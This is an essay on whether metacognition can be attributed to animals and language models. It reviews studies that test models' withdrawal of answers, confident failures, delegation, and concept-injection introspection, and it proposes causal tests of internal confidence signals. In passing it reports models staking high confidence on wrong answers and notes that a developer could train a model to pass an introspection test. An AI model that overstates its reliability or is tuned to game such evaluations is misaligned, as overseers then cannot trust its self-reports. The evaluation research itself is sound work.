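In the program that withholds answers below 0.7, nothing in the code seemed to settle whether "0.6" meant the chance of rain or the chance of a correct answer. On the guidance account, the number represents something about the answer when the program uses it to withhold that answer. If another part of the program uses the same number to recommend an umbrella, the number represents something about the weather in that use.

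In a reaching arm, the error that steers the hand represents the hand, but whether it also represents the forward model it corrects depends on whether correcting the model is an action. Rosenberg and Anderson count a cognitive process as an action only if it is under intentional control, which they explain as openness to influences such as attention, assent and conscious self-criticism. Correcting a forward model probably fails this test, but so does the reasoning program when it stops using a contradictory pair of statements, because it has no conscious self-criticism. A strict reading of the condition therefore rules out both the claim that the error represents the forward model and the claim that Anderson and Perlis's own programs represent their contradictions, while a looser reading allows both.

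Anderson and Perlis add in *The roots of self-awareness* that mental tokens representing the self must have certain motivational properties. On their view, if a programmer renames a program's store "my beliefs", the word "my" represents the program to itself only if it plays the right part in what moves the program to act. Giving the word that role takes more than renaming the store, though a programmer might still be able to do it.

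Carruthers can accept the guidance account for flies and printers and still think that a thought about one's own mind requires more. In his reply to commentators, *Mindreading underlies metacognition* (2009), he maintains that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, as they interpret others. A signal that guides a search doesn't interpret the search as remembering. Anderson and Perlis think their looser notion of aboutness would also allow people to respond to other minds without thoughts about those minds' thoughts, so they reject the standard that Carruthers applies to both understanding oneself and understanding others.

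The guidance account is also less helpful with the monkeys than it first appears. A man who gives up a memory search acts on the search itself, whereas a monkey that declines a test acts on a screen to get food. Carruthers can therefore say that the signal guides action towards the food and represents only the monkey's prospects of getting it. Rosenberg and Anderson allow that an action can involve something besides its target if the subject's reason for acting assumes information about that thing, but they leave open how to decide what the subject's reason is. Proust would say that the monkey declines because its memory is poor, while Carruthers would say that it declines because the test is a bad bet, and the guidance account can fit either description.

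### Difficulty as a step towards self-knowledge

The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a stronger consensus that many animal tests provide evidence of procedural metacognition. Why procedural metacognition should count as metacognition is still an open question. Langland-Hassan gives a reason that doesn't depend on what the animal's signals represent. He is willing to treat opting out as a response to difficulty, which is a fact about the task, and asks what a creature with more concepts could do with that response.

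People can use the outward-looking method to find out what they believe. For cases where they have no opinion, his rule is that they should believe they don't know the answer if the question is very difficult. The difficulty must be what the person experiences when trying to answer the question. A meteorologist can't conclude that she doesn't know the answer to a question about cloud formation from the fact that most people find it difficult.

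A monkey might judge a question difficult, but drawing a conclusion from that about its own state of mind requires a concept such as uncertainty. Langland-Hassan thinks Proust's double accumulator could explain how the judgement of difficulty works. He would therefore treat self-directed metacognition as one capacity with a procedural part and a conceptual part, and the understanding of other people as a separate ability. Proust instead draws the boundary between procedural metacognition and the conceptual kind, which applies to both oneself and others. Carruthers would dispute the separation.

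On this proposal, the student has full metacognition if she finds the words easy to recall and concludes that she knows them. The thermostat doesn't have even a component of metacognition, because no rule leads from a cold room to a belief about what one knows. The error in a reaching arm isn't a judgement that the woman can use in an inference, and if she notices that a cup is hard to reach, she learns about her reach, not her knowledge. The program has something like a judgement of difficulty, and a programmer could make it print "I don't know" whenever the number falls below 0.7. But unless the program has the concept of knowing, it has only a component of metacognition.

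Proust wants more than the status of a component. Telling letters apart is part of reading, but a pigeon that can tell an A from a B can't read, even a little. She could also object that the rule sometimes gives the wrong result. The man on the platform finds it very hard to recall his neighbour's surname, so the rule has him believe he doesn't know it, but he does know it and feels that he does. His feeling predicts whether the search will succeed, while difficulty alone doesn't. Langland-Hassan could refine the rule so that the man believes he doesn't know only when the search also seems hopeless, but the man would then be relying on a signal close to the one Proust describes.

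A critic can also ask why difficulty should be special. A reader of Proust's post *How does metacognition work?* asked whether darkness is metacognitive. He slows down or turns on the hall light when he checks on his daughter at night, so he suggested that his experience of the dark makes him sensitive to how well he can see. Proust replied that darkness is something we monitor, not a mechanism that detects and corrects errors, and that a person can learn to press a switch in the dark without assessing her chance of misperceiving. But darkness fits Langland-Hassan's pattern well. "If it is dark, believe that you cannot see what is in the room" leads from a fact about the world to knowledge of one's own limits. Langland-Hassan distinguishes difficulty from the heat of a room because difficulty is closely connected with our idea of ourselves as thinkers who can be wrong. Darkness has some of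 that connection, so he may have to accept that a moth avoiding dark places also has a component of self-knowledge, or explain why difficulty is connected more closely.

Nicholson and colleagues' results with autistic people are mixed evidence for the proposal. The participants opted out normally but judged their own confidence less accurately, as expected if they could sense difficulty but had trouble with the conceptual step. However, the two abilities were almost unrelated, whereas if explicit confidence depends on sensing difficulty, people who sense it better should be somewhat better at both. Differences between people in the conceptual step might be large enough to hide the connection. Researchers could check by making questions feel harder without changing what people know, for example by printing them faintly. If the two abilities share a component, people should opt out more often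 and report less confidence.

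## What each view requires of tests on AI systems

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After each answer, an assessor asks it to keep or withdraw the answer. The model withdraws 30 answers, 25 of them wrong. Of the 70 it keeps, 55 (79%) are right. If it had withdrawn 30 answers at random, about 12 would have been wrong, and its accuracy on the rest would have stayed at about 60%.

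On the self-evaluation view, this is good evidence of metacognition if a signal about how the answering went caused the withdrawals. But the same figures could come from a rule about topics. If 30 of the questions concern minor medieval battles and the model got only 5 of those right, withdrawing every answer about a battle would also remove 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Like the stored average that could explain the dolphin's choices, such a rule tracks which kinds of question are hard, not how this attempt went. The assessor can check whether withdrawals are related to errors within each topic. Under the rule, they would be unrelated, because the model would withdraw every battle answer and no others.

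On the metarepresentation view, it would not be enough for the model to withdraw the answers it should within each topic. A model that has answered "Lima" and gives a low probability to Lima being the capital of Peru has a doubt about Peru. To count as metacognitive, it would have to represent "Lima" as its own answer, and perhaps as something it believed or guessed.

When the assessor asks a model whether to keep its answer, the text the model is processing contains both the question and the answer, a complication that rarely arises with monkeys. A second model could read that text and judge the answer too. If the second model picked out the errors equally well, the first model's judgement would need only public information, in Hampton's sense, and would be closer to grading someone else's answer than to monitoring its own thinking.

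### Keeping and withdrawing answers

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 language models a test much like the invented one. It has 524 items in six tasks, for a total of 10,480 evaluations. In five of the tasks, the models learn made-up words, judge whether claims are true, interpret what speakers mean, resist distracting context, or compare numbers such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer, the model must keep or withdraw it, and bet or decline to bet that it is correct. In the sixth task, the model makes a choice before answering instead. Cacioli adapted the choice to keep or withdraw an answer from Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, in which people decided which of their answers to volunteer.

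His main measure is the withdraw delta,

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

In the invented case, the delta is 25/40 − 5/60, or about 54 percentage points. A model that withdraws everything or nothing has a delta of zero.

Eight models had average deltas of 15 points or more, which Cacioli calls selective sensitivity. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether or not they were right. One model, DeepSeek R1, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers although it scored 100% on four of the five tasks. The other six fell between these profiles. The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. GLM-5 fell just short of the 15-point threshold, at 14.6, and Cacioli found that moving the thresholds by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

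For very accurate models, the deltas depend on few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.7% on the 88 number comparisons, so it made two mistakes. Its delta on that task was 93 points, which is possible only if it withdrew both. If the average gives the five tasks equal weight, those two answers account for nearly half of its average delta of 39.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro made one error on the 98 word-learning items, so its rate of withdrawing wrong answers on that task is based on a single answer. Cacioli ran each item once per model and lists small samples and the lack of repeated testing among the limitations.

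He also reports a correlation of 0.16 between delta and accuracy, which is close to no relation, though he describes the ranking by delta as largely the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. A correlation that weak is less surprising than a reversal and fits the idea that answering well and knowing which answers are good are separate abilities.

Following Nelson and Narens, Cacioli says that the models that keep every answer fit a pattern of monitoring without control. Their behaviour doesn't support that label over its opposite, control without monitoring, which Cacioli's introduction defines as applying a blanket policy. Keeping every answer is a blanket policy, and it doesn't show that a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. To show monitoring without control, he would need independent evidence of monitoring, such as a signal inside the model that predicts its errors.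 Without that evidence, a Gemini model that always keeps its answers might have an accurate signal and not use it, or it might have no such signal.

A model that doesn't withdraw an answer might also be using its monitoring signal sensibly. If errors carry no penalty, it has no reason to withdraw an answer that has any chance of being right. Cacioli's probe for withdrawal doesn't state a penalty for errors, so models may assume different ones.

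The sixth task does have stated payoffs. The model can answer directly for full credit if it is right and none if it is wrong, ask for a hint and earn at most half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the items directly, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors without regulating. But a hint can be worth more than a direct answer only when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average credit of 0.91, so few items can have been that hard for it. Gemini 3 Flash, which Cacioli places among the blanket-confidence models, earned the highest score on the task, 0.939. The rats in Foote and Crystal's experiment likewise had payoffs that gave them no reason to decline. A fairer test would use questions the model gets right less than half the time, so that answering everything directly would lose it credit.

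On the self-evaluation view, the eight selective models provide evidence of coupling, though the battery doesn't show how much of it comes from cues in the items. Some kinds of item were much harder than others: 17 of the 20 models got all six adversarial items in the word-learning task wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer. A model that learned in training which kinds of question tend to produce wrong answers could withdraw selectively without monitoring any single attempt. On the metarepresentation view, the battery establishes very little either way, since a model can represent its own answers and still keep them all.

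### Failing with confidence

An assessor may care more about whether a model does anything about its doubtful answers than about whether it can identify them. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested 16 models on both. He measured confidence in five ways: how many points a model bets on its answer, whether it skips the question, whether it chooses an easy question over a hard one, whether it hands the question to a tool or a person, and how much its wording hedges. He then gave the models 597 practical tasks that each need two skills, such as one the model is good at and one it is bad at.

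Wang calls a subject weak for a model if the model's accuracy there in an earlier test was below its own median. His main measure is the confident failure rate, which is the share of task parts in weak subjects that the model attempted on its own and got wrong. Handing the work over does not count as a failure. The average rates under four conditions were as follows.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
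| --- | --- |
| The model has no information about its weaknesses | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores from the earlier test | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and instructions on how to act on them | 0.514 |
| A separate program takes weak subjects away from the model | 0.143 |

Showing a model its scores made no significant difference, and adding instructions helped somewhat. The large drop came when the model no longer made the decision. Wang concludes that the obstacle is control, not monitoring, and that builders should measure reliability from outside and enforce limits through the system's design.

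The fall in the confident failure rate from 0.600 to 0.143 partly reflects the way Wang counts. A program that handed over every task would have a confident failure rate of zero and would be useless. In Wang's test, the model would have got 38.7% of the handed-over tasks right. When the person or tool receiving the work was right only about half the time, the share of tasks that ended well still rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller gain than the fall in confident failures suggests. That fall is 76% in Wang's averages, but he elsewhere estimates that silent failures would drop from about 562 to 214 in every 1,000 tasks, which is 62%.

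The claim that the models know more than they act on needs evidence that they know. Wang relies partly on what he calls the MIRROR gap, the difference between a model's accuracy when it also has to place a bet and its accuracy when it answers freely. Neither accuracy measures confidence, so the gap doesn't show what a model knows about itself. Wang also builds an index by subtracting the rate of appropriate action from the gap. He reads a negative score as a sign that a model knows better than it acts, but a model that never failed with confidence would have the most strongly negative score. He treats the index as secondary and bases his argument on the four conditions.

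The bets themselves are better evidence. Wang compares how much the models staked with how often they were right, and the average mismatch ranged from 0.083 in the best-calibrated model to 0.526 in the worst. A mismatch of 0.526 is hard to explain as partial self-knowledge that the model fails to use. The models also overestimated how well they would do on questions that combined two subjects. Every model's average confidence was above 0.73, but none got more than 54% right. So some of the 16 models may have an accurate signal that does not guide them, while others seem to have no accurate signal.

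On the self-evaluation view, it matters where the coupling is in the fourth condition. The separate program has information about the model's reliability and controls what the model does, so the pair satisfies the X and Y definition of metacognition. But the program relies on a table of past scores by subject, so it follows the same kind of rule as withdrawing every answer about battles. It cannot distinguish a good attempt in a weak subject from a bad one. The model itself doesn't monitor anything in this condition, just as a driver isn't monitoring his own tiredness when his employer limits his hours.

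The second condition is the most interesting on the metarepresentation view. A model that is told its accuracy in geometry is 35% has information about itself, though it got that information the way it would get information about anyone else. If it concludes "I am unreliable at geometry" and still goes ahead, then, like the woman with the brain injury, it has a thought about its abilities that fails to guide it. Wang's method cannot show whether models draw that conclusion, because he had access to them only through their public interfaces. He leaves open whether the gap reflects missing information or a failure of control.

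### Two games and an injected thought

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, took his methods from research on animals because a language model's statements about itself are poor evidence. Developers train models on human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description without examining anything. He therefore designed games in which a model has to use its confidence to do well.

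In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a hard question itself or leave it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and it tries to maximise the team's correct answers. Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. He then controlled statistically for topic, type of answer, question length and other surface features, a check that the invented case lacked. The remaining correlation was usually positive but small. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between having been right before and choosing to answer was 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For models that return the probabilities they give to each possible answer, Ackerman could use the spread of those probabilities as a measure of uncertainty, and the correlation then reached almost 0.5.

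The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised its team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Ackerman found that models could succeed even when they output only the choice to answer or delegate. This makes response competition a less likely explanation, because the models did not have to write a candidate answer that could crowd out the choice to delegate.

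In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, even if it was right, and asks for a different answer without showing it the earlier one. To succeed, the model has to work out which answer it would have given and avoid it. He compared the results with a neutral version, in which he told the model that its reply was lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often in the game. A model might also do this by choosing at random, choosing something implausible or adding noise to its choice, so he tested for each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

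This test is closer than the Delegate Game to what the metarepresentation view requires, because the model needs its own answer and not only the truth about the question. But it need not represent that answer as its own. If "Lima" is the strongest candidate and "Cusco" the second, a mechanism that suppresses the strongest candidate will produce "Cusco", and the assessor will see a changed answer. Ackerman also found that models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. A person who could work out what she would have said would find this easiest when she was sure, so the models seem to be doing something different.

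In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, changed the internal states of the company's Claude models while keeping the questions the same. He sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must also depend causally on the state. Training alone could produce a model's statement that it is a language model, so that statement fails this criterion. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can read back. Finally, the description must come from an internal representation of the state itself, such as a representation of *a thought about love*, rather than from an impulse to say "love". Lindsey calls this a metacognitive representation.

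To test the criteria, he recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. They almost never reported an injected concept when there was none.

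Lindsey argues only indirectly that his experiment meets the fourth criterion. He argues that a yes-or-no question prevents the injected concept from simply appearing in the reply. A model with an injected thought about bread might say "bread", but to say "yes, I notice an unexpected thought" it must have registered something about the thought, perhaps only that the activity was unusual. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald have repeated the experiment on open models and examined a rival explanation, which they call probability matching. On this explanation, the injection makes the ordinary text of the conversation look improbable to the model, which therefore reports an anomaly. The report would then be a judgement about the text, much as Perner holds that "this one is difficult" is a judgement about the trial.

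Lindsey's criteria do not require control. A model that met all four but never used what it noticed would still be introspective by his definition, so the criteria belong with the metarepresentation view. He tested control separately by telling models to think about aquariums while they copied out an unrelated sentence. Their internal activity moved toward the pattern for aquariums, and it moved less when he told them not to. This is control of an internal state on request, but it isn't evidence of coupling between monitoring and control, because nothing suggests that the models checked their progress and adjusted.

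### Which view assessors assume

People who design AI tests seldom say which of the two views they hold, but their definitions usually commit them to one. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, come close to the self-evaluation view. They count monitoring as metacognitive only when what the system tracks is available for later evaluation or control, and they object to research that treats a well-calibrated confidence score as the end of the matter. They set out the steps as a chain,

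*u* → *z* → *a* → *h*.

Here *u* is an intermediate product of the system, such as an estimate of uncertainty, *z* is that product interpreted as a signal for regulation, *a* is the action the signal leads to, and *h* is the system's later state. In the invented case, *u* might be a wide spread of probability over possible answers, *z* the classification of the answer as unreliable, *a* withdrawing the answer, and *h* a record that makes the model more careful with the next question. *u*, *z* and *a* are enough for metacognition, and *h* appears only in stronger cases.

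This definition differs from Proust's in two ways. First, Ji and colleagues use *metacognition* to refer to a functional capacity, not conscious awareness, which removes the main condition that excluded simple systems in her account. The program that withholds answers below 0.7 therefore meets their definition, because its number is *u*, falling below the threshold is *z*, and withholding is *a*. Second, their definition uses the terms "available" and "evaluation or control", so an accurate signal that a model could use but doesn't would qualify, as it would under the dispositional version of the coupling requirement.

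*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) builds control into the definition more firmly. It proposes five measures for AI agents, which are systems that run a language model repeatedly with tools and memory to finish a task. One is metacognitive monitoring, defined as tracking the system's own reasoning, estimating the gaps in its knowledge and using the estimate to regulate the whole run, so "monitoring" here includes control. The suggested signs are calibrated confidence, accurate predictions of success on new tasks, more computation on harder problems, noticing a failure without prompting, and changing strategy. An agent with excellent calibration that never acted on it would do well on the first two and badly on the rest, and a single score between 0 and 1 would not show that it had monitoring without control. The paper cites MIRROR as a case of monitoring without control,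 but Wang's data support that reading more strongly for some models than for others.

One proposed test of AI agents varies how hard their tasks are. This is a reasonable way to see whether an agent spends more effort on harder work, but it changes the question along with the agent's state. An agent that had learned that long questions are hard would pass even if it didn't monitor its own state.

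Other researchers use the word "metacognition" in ways that fit neither view. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found that the concept has no clear definition when applied to language models. One group they cite defines it as the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations, which would fit the metarepresentation view if the representations are about the model's own abilities. Another uses "metacognitive confidence" to mean a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as keeping up performance by changing strategy when a task changes, and asks for observable signs of this, so his definition covers only adaptive control. Often the word means only that a model looks at its first answer and revises it. Liu and colleagues cover all of these uses, which is reasonable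 for a survey, but an assessor who combines results from studies with different definitions may be averaging the abilities to describe, to detect and to adjust.

The best-known list of signs of consciousness in AI treats monitoring and the use of its results as separate signs. The list comes from a report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, which Simon and Long (2023) summarise in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*. The report takes indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness and asks whether AI systems have them. Four of the indicators come from higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious because the system represents or monitors that state. One of these four is metacognitive monitoring that separates reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another is agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs, with a strong disposition to update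 the beliefs in line with the results of that monitoring.

Since these are separate items, a system can have the first and lack the second. An assessor would record that it monitors its perceptions but does not use the results, and would count this in its favour, although less than if it did both. On the strict self-evaluation view, monitoring doesn't count until it guides something. The strong metarepresentation view requires the concept of perceiving, which a system doesn't need in order to separate a reliable signal from noise. The indicators are meant as evidence about consciousness, not as a definition of metacognition. The first item also concerns only perception, so using it as a test for metacognition would not settle whether a model can tell that it has misremembered a fact, such as the capital of Peru.

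### Four outcomes

The invented test can come out in several ways, and the two views agree about fewer of them than one might expect.

| Outcome | What the model does with its 100 answers | Self-evaluation view | Metarepresentation view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and used | Withdraws 30, of which 25 are wrong | Metacognition, once the assessor has ruled out cues such as topic | Undecided, because the model may represent only how likely each answer is to be true |
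| Accurate but unused | Marks the same 30 as doubtful but submits all 100 | No metacognition on the strict version; on the functional version, metacognition if the marking comes from a mechanism for guiding answers | Metacognition if the marks express a representation of its own answers, whatever it does next |
| Blanket policy | Keeps all 100, or withdraws all 100 | No evidence of coupling | No evidence either way |
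| Neither | Marks and withdraws answers at random | No evidence of coupling | No evidence of an accurate self-representation |

The choice of view matters most in the second row, and Wang's models are the nearest real example. An engineer who held the strict self-evaluation view would say that such a model lacks metacognition and would try to connect its confidence to its choices. One who held the metarepresentation view would say that it has metacognition but bad judgement. Both would probably make the same repair, but they would describe the model differently to a regulator. If a rule required "metacognitive ability", the model would pass under the metarepresentation view and fail under the strict self-evaluation view.

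An assessor could still use the marks in that row. If the assessor discards the 30 answers that the model marked as doubtful, accuracy on the rest is 79%, the same as if the model had withdrawn them. Shea and colleagues describe people using each other's confidence reports in this way. When the assessor does this, the model and the assessor together have a link between monitoring and control that the model lacks on its own.

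A blanket policy of keeping every answer needs careful interpretation because, as Cacioli's payoffs illustrate, the model may have weighed each answer and found it worth keeping. The assessor can check by raising the penalty for errors. If the model begins to withdraw its worst answers, the blanket policy was deliberate. If it still keeps everything, that begins to look like evidence that it lacks a link between monitoring and control.

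The table has no separate row for a model whose signal is stable but wrong, like Nelson and Narens's fun-house mirror. Such a model would withdraw the same 30 answers every time, for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Judged by accuracy, it belongs in the last row. On the self-evaluation view, however, it still has coupling and therefore metacognition, though of a bad kind. On the metarepresentation view, a false belief about one's own answers still counts because it is about those answers. Neither view makes accuracy part of metacognition. Tests rely on accuracy because it is the easiest way to show that withdrawals depend on something, so they will miss a model that monitors itself consistently but badly.

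### Changing the confidence signal

The self-evaluation view is a claim about what causes the withdrawals, so the natural way to test it is to change the proposed cause. Following Lindsey's method, the assessor first compares the model's internal activity after right and wrong answers to one set of questions, and finds a pattern that separates them. This pattern is the candidate confidence signal. The assessor then gives the model a new question, lets it answer, and strengthens or weakens the pattern before asking whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The text of the question and answer stays the same, including the topic, the length and anything else a second model could read. If the withdrawals change with the signal, the signal causes them.

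Payoffs make the prediction more precise. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and a withdrawn one earns nothing. The model should keep an answer when its probability *p* of being right is above 0.5. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the expected score for keeping an answer is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, and the threshold rises to 0.75. A model whose signal is 0.6 should keep the answer under the first scoring rule and withdraw it under the second.

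| Signal, with question and answer unchanged | An error costs one point | An error costs three points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowered to 0.4 | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Left at 0.6 | Keep | Withdraw |
| Raised to 0.8 | Keep | Keep |

A model that withdraws by topic would behave the same in all three rows, since the topic is the same. So would a model that has an accurate signal but doesn't use it. The experiment can still distinguish the two, because the second model's signal would predict its errors when the assessor left the signal unchanged.

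This test could mislead if the pattern simply makes the word "withdraw" more likely. The assessor should therefore swap the labels, so that "A" sometimes means keep and sometimes withdraw, and check whether the same change makes the model ask for a hint or hand the question to a teammate. A random pattern of the same strength should have no such effect. The change must also come after the answer, because weakening the signal earlier might make the model answer differently, and the assessor would then have altered the thinking itself rather than the monitoring of it. Results from injected activity also may not carry over to ordinary use, as Lindsey warns about his own experiments.

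Some evidence suggests that such a signal exists. Ackerman found that the spread of a model's answer probabilities correlates with whether it later delegates, which implies that both depend on something inside the model. He points out that the model can't use those probabilities when it makes its choice, since they come from its last layer, and he names finding the internal signal as a next step. A successful test would satisfy a defender of the X and Y definition. Proust would still ask whether the model as a whole is an agent that can follow or disregard the signal, and whether it feels anything. Varying the payoffs and the available actions partly addresses the first question but not the second.

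### Finding a representation of the model's own answer

Even if the same experiment succeeded completely, it might not show metacognition on the metarepresentation view. Carruthers could say that the signal represents the probability that Lima is the capital of Peru, and that the model withdraws the answer because that probability is too low to justify giving it.

The first is to remove every cue that would let the model succeed without information about itself. Ackerman's controls for topic, length and type of answer do part of this. A stronger control uses a second model. Ackerman notes that Binder and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, define introspection by comparing what a model can tell about itself with what an outsider could tell. An assessor can give the questions and answers to another model of about the same ability and have it predict which answers are wrong. If the second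 model does as well as the first, the first model's success so far doesn't require self-knowledge. This control doesn't rule out success based on what a model learned about itself in training. Ackerman allows that a developer may have taught a model which kinds of question it is bad at. Such a model would beat an outsider by using a belief about itself that it never checked against the present case.

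The second requirement is to find a state that represents the answer as the model's own. The probability that Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't depend on who gives the answer. An assessor can therefore keep the question and the answer, "Lima", the same and vary whether the model or somebody else produced the answer. A state that represents the answer as the model's own should differ between the two versions, while a state that represents only facts about Peru should stay the same.

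Telling the model whose answer it is doesn't help, because the difference is then in the text. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words avoids this. He put a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 said it had been an accident. When he added the pattern for bread to the model's activity at an earlier point in the conversation, it accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activity. This is the best evidence so far that a model's judgement about its own output can rest on its own past processing. However, it concerns whether the model intended a word, not whether it was right about a fact.

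A full test would combine the two and make a prediction that the self-evaluation view does not require. The assessor would look for a state that marks an answer as the model's own, then suppress it. The model should stop agreeing that *it* got the question wrong but still say that Lima isn't the capital. If both judgements changed, the state was about Peru. If neither changed, a scientist could read the information from the model, but the model did not use it. Finding such a pattern with statistical tools is therefore not enough, just as the patterns that Anderson's frog never used represented nothing to it. So the metarepresentation view also requires a causal experiment, but with a different target.

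The strong version requires still more, because a concept of belief has to work for other people and other attitudes. The assessor would have to show that the model uses the same internal resource for "I believed it was Lima", "I only guessed" and "Ana believes it was Cusco". Ordinary stories about people with false beliefs would be a poor test, because models' training text is full of them. A better test would use new cases in which the model has to treat its own earlier mistake and Ana's in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if an intervention that damaged its handling of one also damaged its handling of the other. On the weak version, the confidence signal could already qualify if it represents the reliability of the model's processing. But the learning heating controller would then qualify too, so reporting that a model had metacognition in this sense would not be very informative.

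Training may also make a positive result easier to get. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to get models to detect injected patterns with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training. This shows that the information is available to a model, but also that a developer could train a model to pass a test for injected thoughts. An assessor would have to vary the test enough to tell a general ability from a trained one.

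Outside assessors can run both experiments on models whose internal parameters are public, as Lederman and Mahowald did for concept injection. For closed models, they depend on the developers to run the experiments or give them access. Lindsey could change the activity inside Claude because he works for the company that makes it. Wang and Cacioli used only the models' written output, so they could test many models from many companies but could say little about what caused a withdrawal.
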